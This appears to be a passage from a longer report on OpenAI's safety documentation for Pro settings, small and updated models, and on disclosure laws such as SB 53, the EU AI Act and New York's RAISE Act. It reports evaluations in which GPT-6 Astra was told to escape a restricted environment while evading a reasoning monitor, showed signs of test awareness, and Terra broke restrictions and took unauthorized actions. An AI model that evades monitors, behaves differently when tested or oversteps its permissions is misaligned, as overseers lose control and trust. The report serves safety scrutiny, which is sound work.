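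Neither result gave OpenAI a reason to treat Pro as Critical, but OpenAI later found faults in both tests and retired them. The DNA test checked designs against another model's predictions, not laboratory measurements, so a high score might not have meant that the DNA would bind. In the protein test, some later OpenAI models inferred from a label in the software that only one protein was correct. That leak could only have raised scores, so it doesn't cast doubt on Pro's zero, though a low score on a flawed test is less reassuring than one on a good test.

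### Cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.5

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on CVE-Bench, in which a model must find and exploit flaws in real web applications without seeing their source code, and reported that both did slightly better than earlier models. It did not run its professional hacking competitions on Pro because GPT-5.5 had already "saturated" them, leaving almost no room for a higher score. That is a good reason to skip them, but Pro could still be better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

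OpenAI's table of simulated network attacks has no column for Pro either. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, where a pass required success in at least one of 16 trials, so testing Pro could have added a pass in only one scenario.

More importantly, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could attack hardened software without human help, which would make it Critical. OpenAI gave the model far more computation than an ordinary user would. The model pursued many lines of research in parallel, sometimes for days, on software such as web browsers, and separate programs checked whether its attacks worked. The model found credible weaknesses but did not produce a complete working attack.

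This test is a much stronger reason to rely on the standard model's results than the shared network alone. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI might be justified in releasing o3-pro without new tests if it had already tested o3 with much more computation per answer. OpenAI did something close to that here. The checking programs were also nearly ideal for choosing among attempts, so Pro's own method was unlikely to do better. If GPT-5.5 could not reach Critical under these conditions, GPT-5.5 Pro probably could not reach it in normal use.

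### Refusals under repeated attempts

For most safety tests, OpenAI still published no Pro results. The GPT-5.5 card's results on refusals, jailbreaks, and whether the model asks for permission before sending messages or spending money are all for the standard model. OpenAI also said the outside evaluators tested versions of GPT-5.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had two pre-launch versions, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one version close to the final model and one that refused less often.

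This leaves open whether Pro's method of choosing among attempts makes harmful answers more likely, the same question that o1-pro and o3-pro had raised.

OpenAI's newer jailbreak test can be used to estimate how often a Pro setting would fail in the worst case, without knowing the method it uses. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives an attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the model as safe only if it avoids harmful help in all of them. A Pro setting that made the same number of attempts and always chose a harmful answer when there was one would fail about as often as the model does in this test. A real Pro setting should do better, because nobody would design it to prefer harmful answers. The estimate would not cover a setting that combined harmless pieces from several attempts into something dangerous.

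### Heavier settings in the GPT-6 card

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family of models before moving on to GPT-6. The review *GPT-5.6 The System Card* describes the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5, but calls OpenAI's card "a light read" that omits many things Anthropic includes in its own.

GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3, 2026. OpenAI reports many results by reasoning effort in its card. Higher effort may differ from a Pro setting, since it may mean longer reasoning rather than parallel attempts, but it raises the same question of how far results at one setting apply to another.

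The answer had serious consequences in cybersecurity, where OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model. Part of the evidence came from tests at an effort level called Ultra, with up to 64 subagents (AI agents that share the work). In these tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's experts supervised the work for safety but gave the model no ideas.

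By contrast, the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets when it tested Astra. The two sets of tests used different targets and methods, so the amount of computation may not explain the difference. Still, Irregular's results alone would have given less reason to rate the model Critical. OpenAI included very heavy parallel computation in its own tests, which made it less likely that a stronger setting would later exceed the rating.

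Another test in the card relies on the assumption that extra computation improves results. To grade Astra on machine-learning competitions, OpenAI produced a set of strong solutions with software that uses additional test-time compute, then ranked Astra's ordinary solutions against them.

In biology, Astra came closest to a Critical threshold in predicting whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy would package properly. It scored 0.528, and OpenAI would have been concerned at 0.600. The April rule suggests that a separate test of a heavier setting would be most useful here, because a moderate improvement could cross the threshold. However, Astra is a better model than GPT-5.6 Sol and still did not improve on its score of 0.529.

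More computation can also change how a model behaves. Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort level Apollo tested and 50.6% at the highest. Such awareness makes good behavior weaker evidence of safety, so safety results may be harder to interpret at higher effort.

Some risks decreased with more reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to escape from a restricted computing environment without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. Astra evaded the monitor more often at low effort. At higher effort, it had more opportunities to mention its secret task by mistake. Testing only the most powerful setting would have underestimated this risk, so neither that setting nor the standard one is enough to assess every kind of risk.

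In late 2026, recent entries on OpenAI's deployment safety site included documents for a cybersecurity version of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Terra and updates to two smaller models. None of the titles mentioned a Pro setting. OpenAI may still have been testing such settings, since it had put the results for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro in the cards for the standard models.

OpenAI did begin to document other products that ran on a model that already had a system card. On September 29, 2026, it added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. For o3-pro, it had written only one sentence in the release notes.

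## Disclosure laws and cards for small and updated models, 2025 to 2026

A reader commenting on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, the March 2026 post about GPT-5.4 Pro, argued that a legal requirement was almost certainly the only way to make companies publish safety evaluation results. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, already went some way towards this. The European Union also had rules, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027.

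OpenAI released all the models from GPT-4 Turbo to o3-pro before any of these rules applied. The rules might not have covered them anyway, because each law depends on the amount of computation used to train a model, which OpenAI does not publish.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications), including those used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The definition does not depend on how well the model performs or what its developer calls it.

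Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which include OpenAI, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. OpenAI can meet the act's reporting requirement by including this information in a system card. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

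"Catastrophic risk" covers much less than a typical system card does. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the term covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. A model might cause such an incident by helping to make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. Risks from publicly accessible information don't count. A report could therefore comply without any scores for hateful content, invented facts or responses to users in distress. It also wouldn't have to cover most of what outsiders later found wrong with GPT-4.1, such as its tendency to stray from its assigned task.

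SB 53 also requires less than SB 1047, the earlier California bill that OpenAI opposed. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists annual third-party audits and safety procedures before training among the requirements that legislators left out. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But developers don't have to publish how much computation they use for training, so someone who notices a missing report often can't tell whether the company had to publish one.

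The act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in a safety framework on its website how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report.

The California Legislature knew that the threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) could miss dangerous models. It wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation.

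### The EU code and New York's RAISE Act

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer can contest the presumption. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them.

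Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the act. A company that follows the code gives the EU's AI Office a full report on a model's risks and safeguards, generally by the day of release. The company publishes a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A small model that scores no higher than its larger relative might qualify for this exemption. Europe's lower threshold leads to more reports than California's, but the public may see fewer of them.

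Under the European Commission's guidelines, later versions that a developer makes from the same original training run count as one model, and the developer updates its existing report when the old assessment no longer holds. A different company that modifies the model generally takes on duties of its own only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

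The bill that New York's legislators first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A clause like this covers some small models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
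| For the public | Safety framework and a report at release | Summaries, where needed to address systemic risk | Much the same as California |
| For the regulator | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Full model report and serious incidents | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
| Modified models | New report if "substantially modified" | Updated report if the old assessment no longer holds | Much the same as California |

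### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the safety framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the longer framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in force for practices that go beyond the law. It differs from the *Frontier Governance Framework* in which models it covers and how much harm it is meant to prevent.

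| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold | Models that meet the legal definitions in California or the EU |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Areas of risk | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
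| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |

The difference in scale is large but may change little in practice, because the upper tiers closely follow the older levels. In biology, for example, Tier 2 roughly matches High, meaning a model can help novices create known threats, and Tier 3 roughly matches Critical, meaning a model can help experts develop new ones. OpenAI can therefore use much the same tests for both frameworks.

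The new framework covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, which resemble the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. However, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not set any tiers for manipulation. It thinks that monitoring a model after release often works better for this risk than testing it beforehand. The framework therefore does not guarantee that OpenAI will bring back the con-artist and secret-word games from the GPT-4.5 card.

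OpenAI's promise to publish is firmer than its earlier one for "major deployments". It documents its assessment of every model in scope in a model report, which it equates with California's transparency report. It also publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches", which allows for something shorter than a system card.

The main weakness is that outsiders cannot tell which models are in scope. OpenAI does not list them or say how much computation was used to train them. It also does not define or use the phrase "substantially modified", although SB 53 calls for it to explain how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

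OpenAI says it will update a model report under the EU rules if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. A Pro setting involves no further training, so it would fit the second example better than the first. OpenAI also says it may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, to decide whether the report needs changing.

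OpenAI promises to consider an update for its most capable models every six months in any case. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is less than a month away. The review may rarely matter at OpenAI's recent pace of releases. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out between March and September 2026, so each of the first three had a successor within six months.

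OpenAI has promised to keep a public changelog of material changes to the framework and to publish each change within 30 days, but it has made no such promise for system cards. Another unexplained edit like the one to the GPT-4.5 card would not break the framework's changelog rule.

### The earlier releases under SB 53

GPT-4.5 would probably need a report if OpenAI released it today. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Nathan Lambert guessed that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much, which would be 2 × 10^26, twice California's threshold. If his rough guess is twice the true figure, GPT-4.5 would fall outside the act. The card OpenAI published in February 2025 already had most of what a report must contain, including the Preparedness results and the work of METR and Apollo Research.

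The phrase "not a frontier model" would also have a different meaning in a document written to comply with SB 53. In 2025 OpenAI could use it for a model that was large but weaker than o1. Under the act, it would be a claim about the amount of computation used in training, and that claim would probably be false for GPT-4.5.

**GPT-4o mini** would almost certainly not need a report. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training data:

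operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released a few months before GPT-4o mini, on about 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that much data would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations. A model with 20 billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion tokens. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o mini's size, but it called the model small and sold it very cheaply, so a trillion parameters is very unlikely.

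California's definition counts the computing power used to train a model and later modify it. If OpenAI distilled GPT-4o mini from a larger model, meaning it trained the new model to imitate the larger one's answers, the definition does not clearly include the computing power used to train the larger model.

**GPT-4.1** is the hardest case because the answer depends almost entirely on the missing figure for its training computation. Price is a poor guide to that figure. GPT-4.1's far lower price suggests a much smaller network than GPT-4.5's, but a company can train a small network for a very long time or sell a large one cheaply.

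Under SB 53, OpenAI would owe a report on GPT-4.1 if and only if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. It would not matter that GPT-4.1 was far better than GPT-4o at repairing software, or that o3 was more intelligent. Johannes Heidecke's two criteria, new modalities and intelligence beyond o3's, would not matter either. The law would replace an argument about what "frontier" means with a question of fact, but only OpenAI knows how many operations GPT-4.1 took.

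**o3-pro**'s status under the act depends partly on what counts as a modification. OpenAI has not disclosed o3's training computation either, so o3 may or may not be a frontier model under the act. If it is, o3-pro is still hard to call a new model, because it used the same trained network. OpenAI could also argue that o3-pro is not a modified model, because the act counts computation spent on training but not on answering. Someone could reply that the act does not define "substantially modified", and that a setting that makes a model noticeably more capable changes it in the way that matters for safety. OpenAI's reading fits the act's definition of a frontier model better, so the act probably still leaves OpenAI to decide whether to test and report on Pro settings separately.

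| Model | Above 10^26 operations? | Report required today? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Probably | Probably |
| GPT-4o mini | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| GPT-4.1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| o3-pro | Unknown, and the same as for o3 | Probably not a separate one |

The EU's threshold would cover more of these models. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-4 exceeded it, so GPT-4.5 would too, and GPT-4.1 quite possibly would. GPT-4o mini would remain doubtful. If it had 20 billion parameters, it would have needed about 83 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, still several times what Meta used.

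### Cards for smaller and updated models

OpenAI now documents many releases that these laws may not cover. In the launch post for GPT-5.4 mini and nano, two small models from March 2026, OpenAI refers readers to a system card addendum on its Deployment Safety Hub. GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released eleven months earlier, had no addendum.

The scores in the post show why a small model needs its own tests. The table gives percentages at each model's highest reasoning setting.

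| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 57.7 | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified, operating a computer | 75.0 | 72.1 | 39.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 93.0 | 88.0 | 82.8 |
| Finding passages in very long texts | 79.3 | 33.6 | 33.1 |

GPT-5.4 mini scored within about three points of GPT-5.4 at repairing software and operating a computer, but 46 points lower on very long texts. Nano did nearly as well as mini on software but far worse at operating a computer. Readers could not have predicted this pattern from GPT-5.4's results alone, and safety results may vary just as much. The similar programming scores also matter for risk because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 High in cybersecurity. Mini cost developers $0.75 per million input tokens, and free users could choose it in ChatGPT.

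Later in 2026, OpenAI gave High ratings to several cheaper or faster models. The *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* describes the first Instant model, a type built for quick replies, that OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, all of which OpenAI treated as High in both areas. In 2024 the company could reasonably assume that a small model was harmless because the larger version was, but that reasoning does not apply when the larger version is rated High.

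OpenAI also began to document updates to models already on sale. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers new versions of Sol and Luna. In it, OpenAI says it runs ordinary safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way, and capability tests at the highest, to find an upper bound. Testing safety at the lowest setting is probably cautious for jailbreaks, since o1 resisted them far better than models that did not reason, but it could miss bad behavior that appears only when a model works on a task for a long time. The document also contains OpenAI's first separate tests for users under 18.

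By late November 2026, OpenAI's hub listed a card for a tool that only classifies images of child sexual abuse and an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6. Luna received updates on October 7 and 29, each with its own document. By contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March without a card or addendum of its own.

SB 53 may have encouraged this change, since a company that is unsure whether an update is "substantial" can avoid the question by publishing a report anyway. But the law cannot be the whole reason, because OpenAI published addenda for two versions of o3 in May 2025, before the bill passed.

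### How an addendum compares with a full card

OpenAI devotes about 50 pages of the full GPT-6 Astra card to alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer and users intend) and to how well people can monitor its reasoning. The Preparedness section begins on page 71.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) has roughly a thousand words and three tables, which cover disallowed content, StrongReject jailbreaks and harmful requests that include images. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards were largely the same as for GPT-5 and referred readers to the GPT-5 system card for the rest.

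Even so, the short document includes bad results that a launch post would probably leave out. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and worse on self-harm requests with images. Both new models did slightly worse in offline tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. When OpenAI compared the models on live conversations before the full launch, GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on emotional reliance, while GPT-5.1 Instant appeared to get worse, though with low statistical confidence.

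The Preparedness section is a single paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat the models as High in biology, and wrote that tests of near-final versions showed no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or self-improvement. It gave no scores, so readers could not check that conclusion. Still, two sentences like these on what OpenAI tested and concluded would have answered the most important question about GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

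The addenda from October 2026 cover much more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is dated October 7, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, is dated October 26. The table shows which tests have their own heading in each document. A honeypot is a planted temptation, which the model encounters here while working on difficult hacking problems.

| Test | GPT-5.1 addendum | Sol and Luna update | Terra addendum | Full Astra card |
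|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users under 18 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful requests to agents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MentalHealthBench | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Respecting warnings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeypot | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of the routine tests in the two newer addenda also appear in the full card, and both addenda add a mental health benchmark that is not in Astra's contents list. The differences between the two addenda partly fit the products. Terra is meant for operating computers, so agent tests are more relevant to it.

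A full card still gives more detail on how OpenAI uses and protects a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the company's internal use of the models, the threats it plans for, and the safeguards against them. It also separates the biology tests for High capability from those for Critical. SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, and the Astra card also has a section on it.

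Terra shows how much a reader can learn from an addendum. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reported that the model matched Astra on a benchmark of professional computer tasks at a tenth of the price per token. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that in nearly 30% of simulated runs, Terra violated restrictions and completed its task by unauthorized methods. The article also reported that Terra took unauthorized actions in 13.75% of cases after it came across messages from other AI agents, and that researchers found evidence it had detected that it was being tested.

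These results come from simulations, so they don't show how often Terra breaks rules in ordinary work. They can still help a company decide whether to let the model fill out forms or enter invoices unsupervised. If OpenAI had documented Terra as it did GPT-4o mini, by pointing to a larger model's safeguards, customers would have had only the benchmark scores to go by.
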